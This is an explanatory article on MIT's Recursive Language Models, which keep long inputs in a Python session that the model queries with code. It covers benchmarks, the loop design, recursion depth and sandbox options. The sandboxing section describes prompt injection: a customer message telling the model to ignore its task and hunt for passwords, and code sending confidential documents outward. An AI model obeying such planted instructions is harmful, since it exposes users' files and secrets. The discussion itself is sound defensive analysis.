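# Recursive Language Models: MIT's method for very long inputs

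## Why long inputs are hard for language models

A Recursive Language Model (RLM) is an ordinary language model that runs inside a program. The program keeps a long input outside the model, and the model writes code to search it and split it up. Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the method in 2025. They designed it for inputs that are too long to fit into a model and for inputs that fit but on which the model performs badly.

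Language models work on tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. A 200,000-word novel is roughly 270,000 tokens. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account in one call. The instructions, the documents, the conversation so far and, in most systems, the answer must all fit in it.

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) lists a window of 272,000 tokens, or about one such novel, for GPT-5, the OpenAI model used in many of its experiments. The large commercial models of late 2026 take between three and four times as much. OpenAI's developer documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists one million for that model, and the vendor CometAPI, citing Google's documentation, gives 1,048,576 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.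 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro already had a million-token window in early 2024, and Meta advertised ten million for Llama 4 in 2025. Models have since become better at using the space.

### Context rot

It is natural to assume that a model handles the 10,000th token of its input as reliably as the 100th. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) is the best-known test of that assumption, and gave the failure its name: context rot is the fall in a model's accuracy as its input grows, even when the input fits in the window. (Chroma sells retrieval software, so it had a commercial reason to welcome the result. It also published the code.)

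Longer tasks are usually harder in other ways too, which makes the effect of length difficult to isolate. Chroma's researchers therefore held the task fixed and changed only the amount of irrelevant text around it. In one experiment, they hid a sentence about a college classmate's best writing tip in a pile of essays or research papers, then asked the model for the tip. They varied the length of the pile and the position of the sentence, and ran their tests on 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Accuracy fell as the pile grew, and it fell faster when the hidden sentence was less similar in meaning to the question. The better models answered even those questions well in short inputs, so the added length must have caused the drop. The position of the sentence made no notable difference. Adding one decoy, such as a tip from a college professor, lowered accuracy, and adding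 four lowered it further.

Users may not notice any of this. *Handling Your Long Context Today & Designing Your Agent Tomorrow* (2026) describes context rot as a problem of quality rather than capacity, because the model keeps producing output while its accuracy declines. In Chroma's tests, the Claude models often declined to answer when unsure, but the GPT models tended to give a confident wrong answer.

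Those models date from mid-2025. Labs now report results on a harder test called MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution). The model is given a long conversation containing several very similar requests, usually eight, and has to pick out one of them, such as the fifth. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, from July 2026, and OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, both include MRCR results. Another test, GraphWalks, gives the model a list of links between points and asks it to follow them outwards from a starting point. Agentpedia reports GraphWalks scores from Anthropic's June 2026 documentation.

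| Model | Test | Shorter inputs | Longest inputs | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | MRCR, OpenAI's version | 100% (256K–512K tokens) | 96.3% (512K–1M) | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | MRCR, OpenAI's version | 91.5% (256K–512K) | 73.8% (512K–1M) | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | MRCR, Google's version | 91.8% (128K, average) | 54.0% (1M) | Google DeepMind |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | MRCR, Google's version | 84.9% (128K, average) | 26.3% (1M) | Google DeepMind |
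| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks | 91.1 (256K) | 79.4 (1M) | Agentpedia |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | GraphWalks | 85.9 (256K) | 68.1 (1M) | Agentpedia |

Scores from different makers are not comparable here because the tests and input lengths differ. Within each row, scores fall as inputs get longer, but GPT-6 Astra's fall very little. In *GPT-6 Astra*, a short comment on the launch, Willison (2026) thought OpenAI might have solved one of the persistent problems with long inputs.

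Zhang and colleagues argue that a model's effective window depends on the task, particularly on how much the work grows with the input. Finding one phrase means finding one thing at any length. Similarly, MRCR has eight similar requests however long the conversation gets. Sorting every line into categories and counting them takes work in proportion to the number of lines. Comparing every line with every other takes work in proportion to the square of that number, and a thousand lines make 499,500 pairs. When they lengthened the input from about 8,000 to 262,000 tokens, GPT-5 kept finding the phrase, but its accuracy at counting declined, and its accuracy on pairs declined at even shorter lengths.

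GraphWalks is closer to this second sort of work, because a longer input means a bigger graph. Chroma objects that its score therefore mixes the effect of length with the effect of difficulty. The objection is fair if the goal is to measure context rot, but it matters less to someone with a long document and a hard question, who faces both at once. A near-perfect MRCR score doesn't show how well GPT-6 Astra would do on a task that depends on every line of the input.

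### The usual remedies

The obvious remedy is a bigger window, but using one can cost more per token. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the model on Amazon's cloud service at $10 per million input tokens in the 272,000-token tier and $20 in the 1.05-million-token tier, with the cheapest routing. A call with 900,000 input tokens thus costs $18 for the input alone, although AWS charges only a tenth of the input rate for text it has stored from an earlier call. Even the larger window is too small for the tasks Zhang and colleagues have in mind, which run to tens or hundreds of millions of tokens.

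Retrieval needs only a small context window. A program splits the documents into passages, ranks them against a query and gives the model only the best matches. BM25, a common ranking method, scores a passage by how often it contains the query's words. Rare words count for more than common ones, each repetition adds less than the one before, and long passages have their scores reduced because they contain more words. Other systems compare embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning.

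Retrieval misses any relevant passage that the ranking fails to match to the question. In an example Chroma gives from the NoLiMa benchmark, the question asks which character has been to Helsinki, and the text mentions only that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. The museum is in Helsinki, but the question and the text share no keywords, so BM25 can't match them. Better ranking might find that passage, but it can't help when the answer depends on the whole input. Counting the complaints among 5,000 customer messages, for example, requires checking every message rather than fetching the best matches. An agent, meaning a model that acts in repeated steps with tools, can keep searching, but each result takes up more of its context window. The January 2026 version of *Recursive Language Models* notes that such agents can only fill the window with snippets until they break down.

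Long-running agents mostly rely on compaction, in which the model replaces earlier text with a summary when its context window fills up. This assumes that some early details will never matter again, and the model has to choose which to drop before it knows what comes next. OpenAI acknowledges in its GPT-6 Astra announcement that each compaction can lose details such as why an attempted fix failed. Its coding agent Codex now has an experimental alternative, in which the model keeps notes that carry over from one window to the next and can search earlier windows for anything the notes left out. This differs from compaction because the full text survives outside the window and the model goes back to it when needed.

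The remaining remedy is delegation, in which a lead agent splits up a job and hands the parts to other agents, each with its own window. By late 2026 this happens on a large scale. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand. Zhang and colleagues object that the delegating systems they knew, mostly from 2025, divide the task but still need the whole input to fit into the lead agent's window. The January version also objects that the lead agent in those systems has to write out each assignment in words, which limits how many it can issue. If each of the 5,000 customer messages in the earlier example needs a 100-token assignment, a model that can write 128,000 tokens in one response can issue only 1,280 assignments. A loop of two or three lines in a computer program would issue all 5,000.

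### The Python session

Other branches of computing met the same difficulty long ago. Databases routinely process files far larger than a computer's working memory by loading one part at a time, and Zhang and colleagues name such "out-of-core" algorithms as an inspiration. Their equivalent of the disk is a Python session, a running program that accepts code in the programming language Python one piece at a time. It executes each piece, shows whatever the code prints, keeps all the variables in memory and waits for more. Programmers call this a REPL, for "read-eval-print loop". Suppose that a variable named `text` holds a collection of documents five million characters long:

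```python
print(len(text))               # the number of characters
print(text[:300])              # the first 300 characters
print(text.count("Helsinki"))  # how often the word occurs
```

The three lines print two numbers and a short excerpt. The five million characters stay in the computer's memory, and no language model has had to process them. In an RLM, the model writes lines like these and receives only what they print.

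### From blog post to third version

Zhang and Khattab first described the idea in a blog post dated October 2025. Scientific American, which puts the post in 2024, reports that Zhang was six weeks into his first year of graduate school at the time. The paper, with Kraska as a further author, appeared on 31 December 2025 on arXiv, an open archive where researchers post work without peer review. Revised versions followed on 28 January and 11 May 2026.

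The paper changed considerably between its first two versions. For version 1, the researchers tested GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model from Alibaba. They compared the RLM with the same model given the whole input, an agent that summarises as it goes, and a coding agent that could also search with BM25 on suitable tasks. They also tested a reduced RLM that could not call other models from its code. In version 2, they presented the method as a formal algorithm, alongside a similar-looking one that they consider badly designed, and trained a small model, RLM-Qwen3-8B, to work as an RLM.

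Version 3 adds tougher comparisons with two coding agents that developers use, Claude Code and OpenCode. It tests Claude Code both as it comes and with context offloading, which means keeping the input in a file or variable instead of in the context window. It also varies the recursion depth, the number of levels of calls that the system allows. Earlier versions covered only an RLM that could call plain models (depth 1) and one that could not call any (depth 0). Version 3 goes up to depth 3, so a called model can itself work as an RLM and call others. It also extends the length comparison from about 262,000 tokens to about a million, and adds a test of long reasoning and an experiment with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers.

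"Recursive Language Models" claimed in the abstracts of its first two versions that RLMs handle inputs "up to two orders of magnitude" beyond the context window, or a hundred times its size. The third version changed this to "more than an order of magnitude", or more than ten times, which fits the data better. The longest inputs in the main experiments run from 6 to 11 million tokens. 11 million is about 40 times GPT-5's window, and a hundred times would be 27 million.

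GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder remained the main models through both revisions. Most of the results in version 3 come from them, so the central comparisons show what an RLM adds to models from 2025. GPT-5's context window is about a quarter the size of GPT-6 Astra's.

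## How the loop works, with the input held as a variable

From the outside, an RLM looks like any other language model: text goes in and text comes out. With the software that Zhang and colleagues released, a programmer writes `rlm.completion(prompt)` where an ordinary program would have `llm.completion(prompt)`. But the prompt goes into a Python session instead of a model's context window, and a model, the root model, works on it by writing code. Zhang and colleagues set out the procedure as Algorithm 1. Here it is in Python style, with plainer names than theirs:

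```python
def rlm(prompt):
    session = start_session(context=prompt)
    session.add_function(call_model)
    history = [describe(session)]
    while True:
        code = root_model(history)
        printed = session.run(code)
        history += [code, shorten(printed)]
        if session.has("Final"):
            return session.get("Final")
```

The first line inside the function stores the whole prompt in the session as a variable. The next line adds a function that lets code in the session call a model. The recursion depth determines whether that model can run a loop of its own. The root model reads only `history`, which initially contains just a description of the session: the length of the prompt, a short excerpt from its beginning and directions for reaching the rest. This description stays about the same size whether the prompt has ten thousand characters or ten million.

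On each turn of the loop, the root model reads the history and writes a piece of code, which the session runs. Any variables the code creates stay in the session. If the code prints something, the program adds the code, a short piece from the beginning of the output, and the output's full length to the history. Once the code has set a variable named `Final`, the loop stops and the user receives the variable's value.

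Zhang and colleagues single out the shortening step as essential. Without it, `print(context)` would put the entire input into the root model's window, defeating the purpose of storing it in a variable. Because the output is shortened, the root model receives only the opening lines and has to handle the rest through code, by searching it, slicing it or passing pieces to another model. Intermediate results also stay out of the window unless the root model prints them, so a list of 5,000 summaries can sit in the session for twenty turns without taking up any of that space.

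Algorithm 1 puts the question into the variable with the documents, which is awkward if the question comes at the end of five million characters. The software therefore accepts an optional `root_prompt`, which the RLM documentation's *Using the RLM Client* describes as a hint that only the root model sees. In the AI company Prime Intellect's version, the prompt goes straight into the root model's window and only additional data stays in the session. This makes little difference for a one-line question, but a long report pasted into the prompt fills the window, as it would with any ordinary model.

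The versions also differ in how they end the loop. In the system that Zhang and colleagues tested, the root model writes either `FINAL(...)`, with the answer in the brackets, or `FINAL_VAR(...)`, with the name of a variable that contains the answer. Models sometimes confuse the two. Prime Intellect instead gives the model an answer variable with two parts, `content` and `ready`. The model can rewrite `content` over any number of turns, and the run ends when the model sets `ready` to true.

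### What the system prompt tells the model

Zhang and colleagues explained how to use the loop to GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder in a system prompt, the instructions a model reads before its task. They used the same text for every task. The prompt includes the input's type, its total length and the lengths of the pieces it comes in. In it, they explain that the variable `context` holds the input, that the function `llm_query` sends text to another model and returns its reply, and that long printed output will be cut short. They also instruct the model to look through the whole input before answering, and to carry out its plan immediately instead of announcing it.

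The prompt also instructs the model to use sub-calls "as much as possible". According to the prompt, each called model can take about 500,000 characters, so sending it ten documents at a time is a reasonable strategy.

Most of the remaining text is code examples. In the simplest, a called model looks for a "magic number" in the first 10,000 characters. Another goes through a book one section at a time and carries notes from each call to the next. A third splits a collection of documents into groups, asks a model the same question about each group, and combines the answers in a final call. The last splits a document at its headings, summarises every section and answers from the summaries. Summarising can lose details, as compaction does, but the full sections remain in the session and the root model can go back to them.

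The prompt has a few errors, which GPT-5 evidently handled. It gives "more than 100 million characters" as an example of an input that isn't very long, and a comment in the same example gives the number of groups as five, but the code makes ten.

Zhang and colleagues varied the examples given to GPT-5 on OOLONG, a test in which the answer depends on nearly every line of the input. Examples raised the score and improved the model's first attempt at splitting up the work, even when they were unrelated to the task. This qualifies the idea that the model works out its own strategy, because it chooses how to divide each input only after reading several demonstrations of how to do it.

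A prompt that suits one model can fail with another. With the prompt written for GPT-5, Qwen3-Coder tried to make a sub-call for everything and made thousands of calls on basic tasks. Zhang and colleagues added a warning to the prompt that calls are expensive and should each cover around 200,000 characters. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, which had a context window of about 32,000 tokens in these experiments, they recommended 10,000 to 15,000 characters per call.

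### A similar design with three flaws

Many agents already run code, search documents and call other models. To show what an RLM adds, Zhang and colleagues compare it with Algorithm 2, a system that has all of these abilities but arranges them badly. On each turn, Algorithm 2's model chooses one action: run code, search, call another model or finish. The program adds the action and its result to the history, and compacts the history when it outgrows the context window.

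Algorithm 2's first flaw is that it starts by putting the full prompt into the history, which brings back both the window limit and context rot. The search action doesn't fix this, because it searches outside documents and leaves the user's prompt in the history.

Finishing causes another problem. The model has to write out its answer token by token, so the answer can't be longer than the window. This sounds harmless, since most answers are short, but some tasks have very long ones. In one RLM run on a task that asks for pairs of users, the answer contained 10,731 pairs. Each takes 15 characters with its line break, which makes about 160,000 characters in all. The root model never wrote them out. Its code assembled the list, joined it into a single text and returned the variable. (The tested RLM does keep part of this flaw as an option, since a model that ends with `FINAL(...)` writes its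 answer by hand.)

The remaining flaw is perhaps the most important, in the view of Zhang and colleagues. Algorithm 2 treats running code and calling a model as separate actions, so the code itself can't call a model. To count the complaints among the 5,000 customer messages, an RLM's root model can write this:

```python
complaints = 0
for message in context:
    reply = llm_query("Is this a complaint? Answer yes or no: " + message)
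    if reply.lower().startswith("yes"):
        complaints += 1
print(complaints)
```

These six lines make 5,000 calls, and the root model reads back only one number. Zhang and colleagues call this ability "symbolic recursion". With Algorithm 2, the model would have to write out every assignment itself. In an RLM, a nested loop could even make a call for every pair of messages, though few people would want to pay for that many calls.

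Stanford's *Recursive LM* (2026), a set of slides about the method, also distinguishes the RLM from most agents, in which the subagent is a tool outside the Python session. The other two flaws are easier to avoid without an RLM. A coding agent that receives the input as a file doesn't have to load it into its window, and it can write a long answer to another file. Compared with such an agent, the RLM mainly adds the ability to call a subagent from inside the code.

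### How many turns fit in the window

The root model still has a context window of its own, and every turn uses up some of it. If the window holds K tokens and each turn adds c tokens of code and shortened output, the history is full after K/c turns. At 5,000 tokens per turn, GPT-5's window allows

272,000 / 5,000 = 54.4,

or 54 complete turns, and slightly fewer once the system prompt has taken its share. Qwen3-8B, with 32,000 tokens, would manage six.

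The limit applies to turns, and a single turn can start any number of sub-calls. If each of the 54 turns started 1,000 calls, and each call read 100,000 tokens, the run would cover 5.4 billion tokens. The window therefore mainly limits how often the root model can look at a result and change its plan, rather than how much text the run can cover.

The limit on turns matters more for some jobs than for others. Checking 5,000 messages the same way takes one turn. So does the book example from the system prompt, even though each call depends on the notes from the one before, because a loop can pass the notes along. But the root model can't step in during that loop if the notes start to go wrong. A hundred-step investigation in which the root model must judge each result before choosing the next step won't fit into 54 turns unless the root model delegates part of the work.

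Zhang and colleagues don't consider the limit fundamental. They point out that the history could also be stored in a variable, although they would usually want to cap the number of turns anyway. According to the RLM documentation, their software allows 30 turns by default and then forces a final answer. At 5,000 tokens per turn, 30 turns would fill a little over half of GPT-5's context window.

The software can also summarise the history as it grows, according to the RLM repository's README. This is compaction, the method RLMs are supposed to improve on, but it should do less damage here because the input and stored results stay in the session in full. The summary only has to preserve the root model's record of what it has tried and found.

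### One run on 1,000 documents

Zhang and colleagues describe in detail a short run on query 74 of BrowseComp-Plus, a test whose questions require facts from several documents. The input was 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens, about 30 times what fits in GPT-5's context window. GPT-5 was the root model, and the smaller GPT-5-mini answered the sub-calls.

The question describes a town with a yearly festival named after a vegetable stew made with fish and a salty condiment. The festival began between 1995 and 2005. The task is to name the winner of the beauty pageant held for its thirteenth anniversary.

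GPT-5 began with a keyword search. Its code looked for nine words and phrases in the documents and, for each one, printed up to five matches with 400 characters on either side. The search took 0.158 seconds. It could produce at most 45 excerpts, or some 36,000 characters, which is roughly 9,000 tokens and about a thousandth of the input.

GPT-5's choice of keywords explains much of the success. "Festival" and "beauty pageant" follow from the question, but GPT-5 also searched for "dinengdeng", "pinakbet", "bagoong", "Agoo", "La Union" and "Dinengdeng Festival", none of which appear in the question. Dinengdeng is a Filipino vegetable stew, bagoong is a fermented fish paste, and Agoo is a town in the province of La Union. GPT-5 had guessed the dish and the town from what it learned in training, before it had seen any of the documents' contents, and needed the documents only for the winner's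 name.

The search also ignored capitalization and word boundaries, so "Miss" would match "mission" and "Agoo" would match "lagoon". It stopped after five matches for each keyword, and a word as common as "festival" could have reached that limit within a few documents. The limit matters less for a word like "dinengdeng", which is probably rare enough for five matches to cover most of its occurrences.

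One of the excerpts, from the document stored as `context[6]`, looked promising. On its next turn, GPT-5 sent this text and the question to a sub-call, stored the reply in the variable `answer6`, and printed it. The reply named Maria Dalmacio as the likely winner.

GPT-5 then made two more sub-calls as a check. In the first, it sent the same article again and asked for the year, the name of the pageant, the winner's full name and whether this was the thirteenth celebration. The reply gave 2017, Miss Agoo 2017 and Maria Camille Dalmacio, and confirmed the clue about the thirteenth celebration. The second sub-call received only that reply and removed the middle name. The first call might have caught a misreading of the article, but neither would have revealed an error in the article itself.

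The answer, "Maria Dalmacio", was correct, and the run cost $0.079, compared with an average of $0.99 for an RLM on this test with the same models. If GPT-5 had sent ten documents to each sub-call, as the system prompt suggested, it would have needed 100 calls to read everything. It needed only three because the answer was in one article and the model had something specific to look for.

A model that learned nothing about a company's internal records in training would have to start its search from the words in the question. A keyword search then has the same weakness as BM25. But an RLM has ways to recover, since the root model can detect a failed search, try other terms, or give the documents to sub-calls to read.

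### The software, and where the code runs

Zhang and colleagues released the software as a Python package named `rlms`. Version 0.1.3 dates from June 2026, according to *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)*, the package's page on PyPI, the public index of Python software. The package works with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, with services that forward requests to many providers, and with models on the user's own computer. It can also save a complete record of each run, including every sub-call, and display it in a viewer, which helps users trace an answer that looks wrong to the faulty step.

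The documentation, which Zhang and colleagues mark as a work in progress, is out of date. It still lists one level of recursion as the package's maximum, but the README in the RLM repository includes a function, `rlm_query`, that starts another RLM from within the code.

Users of the package have to decide where the model's code will run. The choice matters because the session executes whatever the root model writes, normally without a person checking it first. The model might overwrite a file by mistake. Worse, the input might contain malicious instructions. If one of the 5,000 customer messages says to ignore the task and look for passwords on the computer, the root model may read this in a printed excerpt and write code that does it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The PyPI page warns of problems with the default setting when malicious users can influence the prompts or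 tools.

By default, the code runs on the same machine as the RLM, inside the same program. The RLM documentation's *LocalREPL* lists six built-in Python functions that this setting blocks, including `eval` and `exec`, which run text as code. The setting still allows `open`, which reads and writes files, and doesn't restrict network access. The RLM README calls the setting generally safe but advises against using it in production (software with real users). It is quick and convenient for a researcher running a benchmark on harmless text, but would be a poor choice for processing customer messages.

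A variant uses IPython, an extended version of the Python session. IPython can run in a separate process, which also lets it stop code that takes too long.

Docker provides a stronger barrier. It runs the code in a container, a closed-off environment with its own files, network settings and processes (RLM documentation, *DockerREPL*). When the code calls a model, the request goes through a small relay program on the host, the machine that runs the RLM. The developers describe the container as fully isolated from the host in the README, but in the RLM documentation's *REPL Environments* they class Docker as non-isolated because it runs on the same machine. The non-isolated label seems the better guide for hostile input, since containers share the core of the host's operating system, and a flaw there could let code escape.

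For full separation, the package can run the code on a cloud service (Modal, Prime Intellect, Daytona or E2B). The RLM documentation's *ModalREPL* describes a temporary virtual machine that can't connect to the host directly. When the code calls `llm_query`, the request waits inside the virtual machine. The host checks for requests every tenth of a second, passes them to the model and sends back the replies. Because the host calls the model, the user's access key can stay on the host, where the code can't reach it.

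This separation has practical drawbacks. Modal's virtual machine shuts down after ten minutes by default. At one second per call, the loop over 5,000 messages would have processed fewer than 600 before the shutdown. The user would have to raise the limit, or the root model would have to use `llm_query_batched`, which sends many calls at the same time. Prime Intellect's service was still in beta in June 2026, and the developers had noticed it ran slowly.

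DSPy, a framework for writing programs around language models, also includes an RLM. According to HexDocs' *Dspy.Predict.RLM*, it runs the code in a version of Python built on WebAssembly, a technology that web browsers use to isolate a site's code from the rest of the computer. DSPy users therefore get some isolation by default, while `rlms` users have to choose it.

Even a perfect sandbox protects only the machine outside it, not the input, which has to be inside so the code can read it. If the sandbox has internet access, code that follows a hostile instruction could send confidential documents to a stranger without touching the host. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the best ways to build guardrails for RLMs remain "highly underexplored".

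## Calling models from inside the code, and how deep to go

The code that a root model writes can call other models through two functions. `llm_query(prompt)` sends a text to a model and returns its reply, as in the loop that counted complaints. `rlm_query(context, query)` starts a new RLM. The text in `context` goes into a fresh Python session, where a model works on it, with its own history and sub-calls, until it has an answer to the query. Both functions return a value that the calling code can store, compare or pass to another call.

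At depth 1, Zhang and colleagues gave the root model only `llm_query`. For deeper runs, they added `rlm_query` and lengthened the system prompt to recommend `llm_query` for simple jobs, such as summarising a passage, and `rlm_query` for jobs that need their own splitting strategy. In the prompt's example, the code passes 500 documents to an inner RLM to find their key themes.

Suppose the 5,000 customer messages come from 20 countries, and the root model has already sorted them into a variable named `by_country`. It could then write:

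```python
reports = {}
for country, messages in by_country.items():
    reports[country] = rlm_query(messages, "What do customers complain about most?")
```

This starts 20 inner RLMs. Each one receives about 250 messages, decides how to divide them and calls models on the pieces. None of that work enters the root model's context, and the 20 reports enter it only if the root model prints them.

The number of calls multiplies with every level. If each loop makes 20 calls, a run at depth 1 makes 20 calls to plain models, a run at depth 2 makes 400, and a run at depth 3 makes 8,000. The depth limit stops this growth by making `rlm_query` act as `llm_query` at the lowest permitted level. The code still runs, but the text then has to fit into one model's context window. DSPy's *RLM* describes a different limit, a cap on the total number of sub-calls in a run. A batch of three prompts counts as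 three sub-calls.

In the GPT-5 experiments, GPT-5 was the root model and the cheaper GPT-5-mini answered the sub-calls, so GPT-5 never called itself, despite the method's name. Zhang and colleagues found that this pairing balanced ability and cost well. In the Qwen3-Coder experiments, Qwen3-Coder filled both roles.

### Why a loop can start thousands of calls

Most agents start a subagent by writing a structured request, usually in a data format called JSON, which the surrounding program reads and carries out. The length of these requests limits how many a model can issue. Providers also cap the number of requests per turn, as Lumer, Paul and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*. The replies normally go back into the model's context window. If each of the 5,000 messages produced a 60-token reply, the replies would take up 300,000 tokens, more than GPT-5's whole window.

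A loop in code avoids all of this, because the model writes the request only once and the replies go into a variable. According to the package's PyPI page, Zhang and colleagues want functions in code to replace JSON requests altogether, for subagents and other tools.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, now offers both routes. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, ordinary subagents handle a few tasks per turn, and their results go into Claude's context window. In a dynamic workflow, Claude writes a script that starts the subagents and keeps their results in the script's variables, and each run can use dozens to hundreds of agents. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, describe this as a mainstream product adopting calls from code, and name OpenAI's Codex as another.

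These subagents can do more than the model behind `llm_query`, which only reads a text and replies. In Lumer and colleagues' system, every subagent can open files, run code and start its own subagents, to a default depth of three. The lead agent writes out its requests when it has one to five items to hand over, and writes a script when it has more.

A loop also makes it easy to start far too many calls. Even with the warning in its prompt that calls are expensive, Qwen3-Coder averaged about 500 sub-calls on the OOLONG questions it answered correctly. GPT-5 made around ten for a simple task.

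### What the models did with the calls

Some runs began with a keyword search, like GPT-5's search for the stew festival, and sent only the promising passages to a sub-call.

When keywords weren't enough, the models usually split the input, queried each piece separately and combined the results. Zhang and colleagues give an example from CodeQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about large collections of program code. GPT-5 had to pick which of four statements about a 900,000-token collection was true. It divided the code into parts, used sub-calls to search each part for clues, and passed the clues to a final sub-call, which chose the right statement. The run cost $0.27. The weakness of this approach is that the final call receives the clues but not the code they came from, so it can't detect anything an earlier call missed.

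Qwen3-Coder split the work further in a run on OOLONG. The input contained 3,182 general-knowledge questions, and the task was to say whether questions about abstract concepts were more or less common than questions with numerical answers. The model first wrote a function that made one sub-call per question, but later switched to batches of 30, with single calls as a fallback if a batch failed. The record of this step lists 382 sub-calls.

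Its answer was correct, although the code that Zhang and colleagues publish for this step covers at most 1,000 of the 3,182 questions. The task explicitly forbids estimates. A sample is good enough to compare two categories if one is much more common than the other, but unreliable if they are about equally common.

For long answers, the code joined the stored pieces at the end, as it did for the list of 10,731 pairs.

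Zhang and colleagues found that a model's first attempt at dividing the work noticeably affected its overall performance. Models often recovered from a poor start, since they could see what their code printed and try something else, but the effect remained.

### A run that lost its answer

Query 3 of OOLONG-Pairs, a variant of OOLONG that asks for lists of pairs, shows how a model can do the hard part and still fail. The root model was Qwen3-Coder, and the input was a list of 787 questions, such as "What does IOC stand for?", each with a date and a user ID.

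Every question belongs to one of six categories, such as location, abbreviation, or "description and abstract concept". The input doesn't label the questions, so a model has to infer each one's category from its meaning. The query is for all pairs of users who each have at least one question in the abbreviation or "description and abstract concept" category.

Qwen3-Coder printed a few lines to learn the format. It then wrote a loop that sent the questions to `llm_query` in batches of 100, with an explanation of the six categories. The eight calls took 77 seconds in total because the system ran them one after another.

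Ordinary code did the rest. It collected the categories for each user, found 131 users with a matching question, and paired them up. The first user has 130 possible partners, the second has 129 that aren't already on the list, and so on:

130 + 129 + ... + 1 = 131 × 130 / 2 = 8,515 pairs.

The models judged 787 questions, and the code then built the 8,515 pairs in about two thousandths of a second. No model had to compare two users, because whether a user qualifies depends only on that user's own questions. But if one of the 131 users was included by mistake, 130 of the pairs are wrong.

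The finished list was now in a variable, and it was correct if the eight replies were correct. Qwen3-Coder tried to return it with `FINAL_VAR`, but the attempt failed and the run continued. The model checked the pairs, printed the first and last ones, and calculated some statistics. Then it classified the questions again with new sub-calls.

It repeated this process five times. When the system prompted it to answer, it wrote out an answer itself instead of returning the stored list, and the answer was wrong. The run cost $1.12.

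Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a prompt they hadn't tuned for Qwen3-Coder and to the model's lack of training as an RLM. The way the loop ends probably also contributed. With Prime Intellect's answer variable, the program could have returned a stored draft when the turns ran out, but only if Qwen3-Coder had saved the list in that variable.

### Scores at depths 1, 2 and 3

Zhang and colleagues ran both models on four tests at each depth. The OOLONG-Pairs score is F1, which falls when a list omits correct pairs or includes wrong ones. All scores are out of 100.

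| Root model | Test | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OOLONG-Pairs | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5 | OOLONG | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5 | BrowseComp-Plus | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5 | CodeQA | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | OOLONG-Pairs | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | OOLONG | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder | BrowseComp-Plus | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
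| Qwen3-Coder | CodeQA | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |

GPT-5's 18-point gain on OOLONG-Pairs is the best evidence for deeper recursion. The cost rose only slightly, from $0.33 per query at depth 1 to $0.39 at depth 3. But the test has only 20 queries, so four going from completely wrong to nearly perfect would account for the whole gain. On the other three tests, GPT-5's scores barely changed or both rose and fell. The variation in its CodeQA scores (62, 66 and 58) looks like chance.

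The system prompt might explain part of the gain, since the depth-2 runs used the longer version with extra advice and an example. But the prompt was the same at depths 2 and 3, so it can't account for the rise from 65.5 to 76.0.

The depth in the table is also a maximum. A root model at depth 3 may call `rlm_query` often, rarely or never, and the scores don't show which. It would be useful to know how many levels the successful runs used.

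With Qwen3-Coder, a deeper limit raised the average cost on every test and usually lowered the score. Zhang and colleagues blame syntax errors, such as a missing bracket, which prevent Python from running the code. Significantly more of Qwen3-Coder's depth-1 runs than GPT-5's contained at least one, even counting only runs that ended in a correct answer. At depth 2, the inner RLMs write code too, so they can make the same errors and return failed results to the outer one. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with the open models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, also found that depth 2 did worse than depth 1.

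The argument is plausible, though limited. Suppose one inner RLM in ten fails because of bad code. If a run starts 20 of them, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. On OOLONG, where the answer depends on nearly every line, one failure can make the total wrong.

BrowseComp-Plus is an exception. Qwen3-Coder's score there rose by 24 points, from 67 correct answers out of 150 at depth 1 to 103 at depth 3, which is too large a change to dismiss as luck. Because of that gain, Qwen3-Coder's average across all four tests fell only from about 43 to 41.5, whereas its average without BrowseComp-Plus fell from 42 to 32.

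A BrowseComp-Plus answer depends on only a few of the 1,000 documents, so most failed sub-calls would involve documents that didn't matter. This might explain why the score didn't fall, but not why it rose. CodeQA answers also depend on a limited number of files, yet Qwen3-Coder's score on that test dropped by 12 points.

The extra depth must have helped on BrowseComp-Plus, perhaps because an inner RLM could search its share of the documents and follow a lead from one to the next, while a plain model could only read what it received and reply. GPT-5 had little to gain because it already scored 91.3 at depth 1.

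Syntax errors probably explain part of the OOLONG results, but they can't explain all of them. The error counts come from depth-1 runs, which contain no inner RLMs. Testing the explanation would require counting errors at depths 2 and 3 and checking whether the runs with failed inner RLMs were the ones that gave wrong answers. The comparison between the two root models also involves different inner models, since GPT-5-mini presumably wrote the inner code in the GPT-5 runs.

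### Is one level enough?

Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab went back to depth 1 for most of their November 2026 experiments. They consider it as expressive as a deeper RLM, meaning it can in principle solve the same problems.

A theorem in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) about models that call themselves seems to contradict this. With a context window of size S and a fixed number of recursion levels, such a model can solve only what a conventional program could solve with memory proportional to S. With deep recursion, it can solve anything a program could solve in a number of steps exponential in S, which computer scientists believe is a much larger class of problems.

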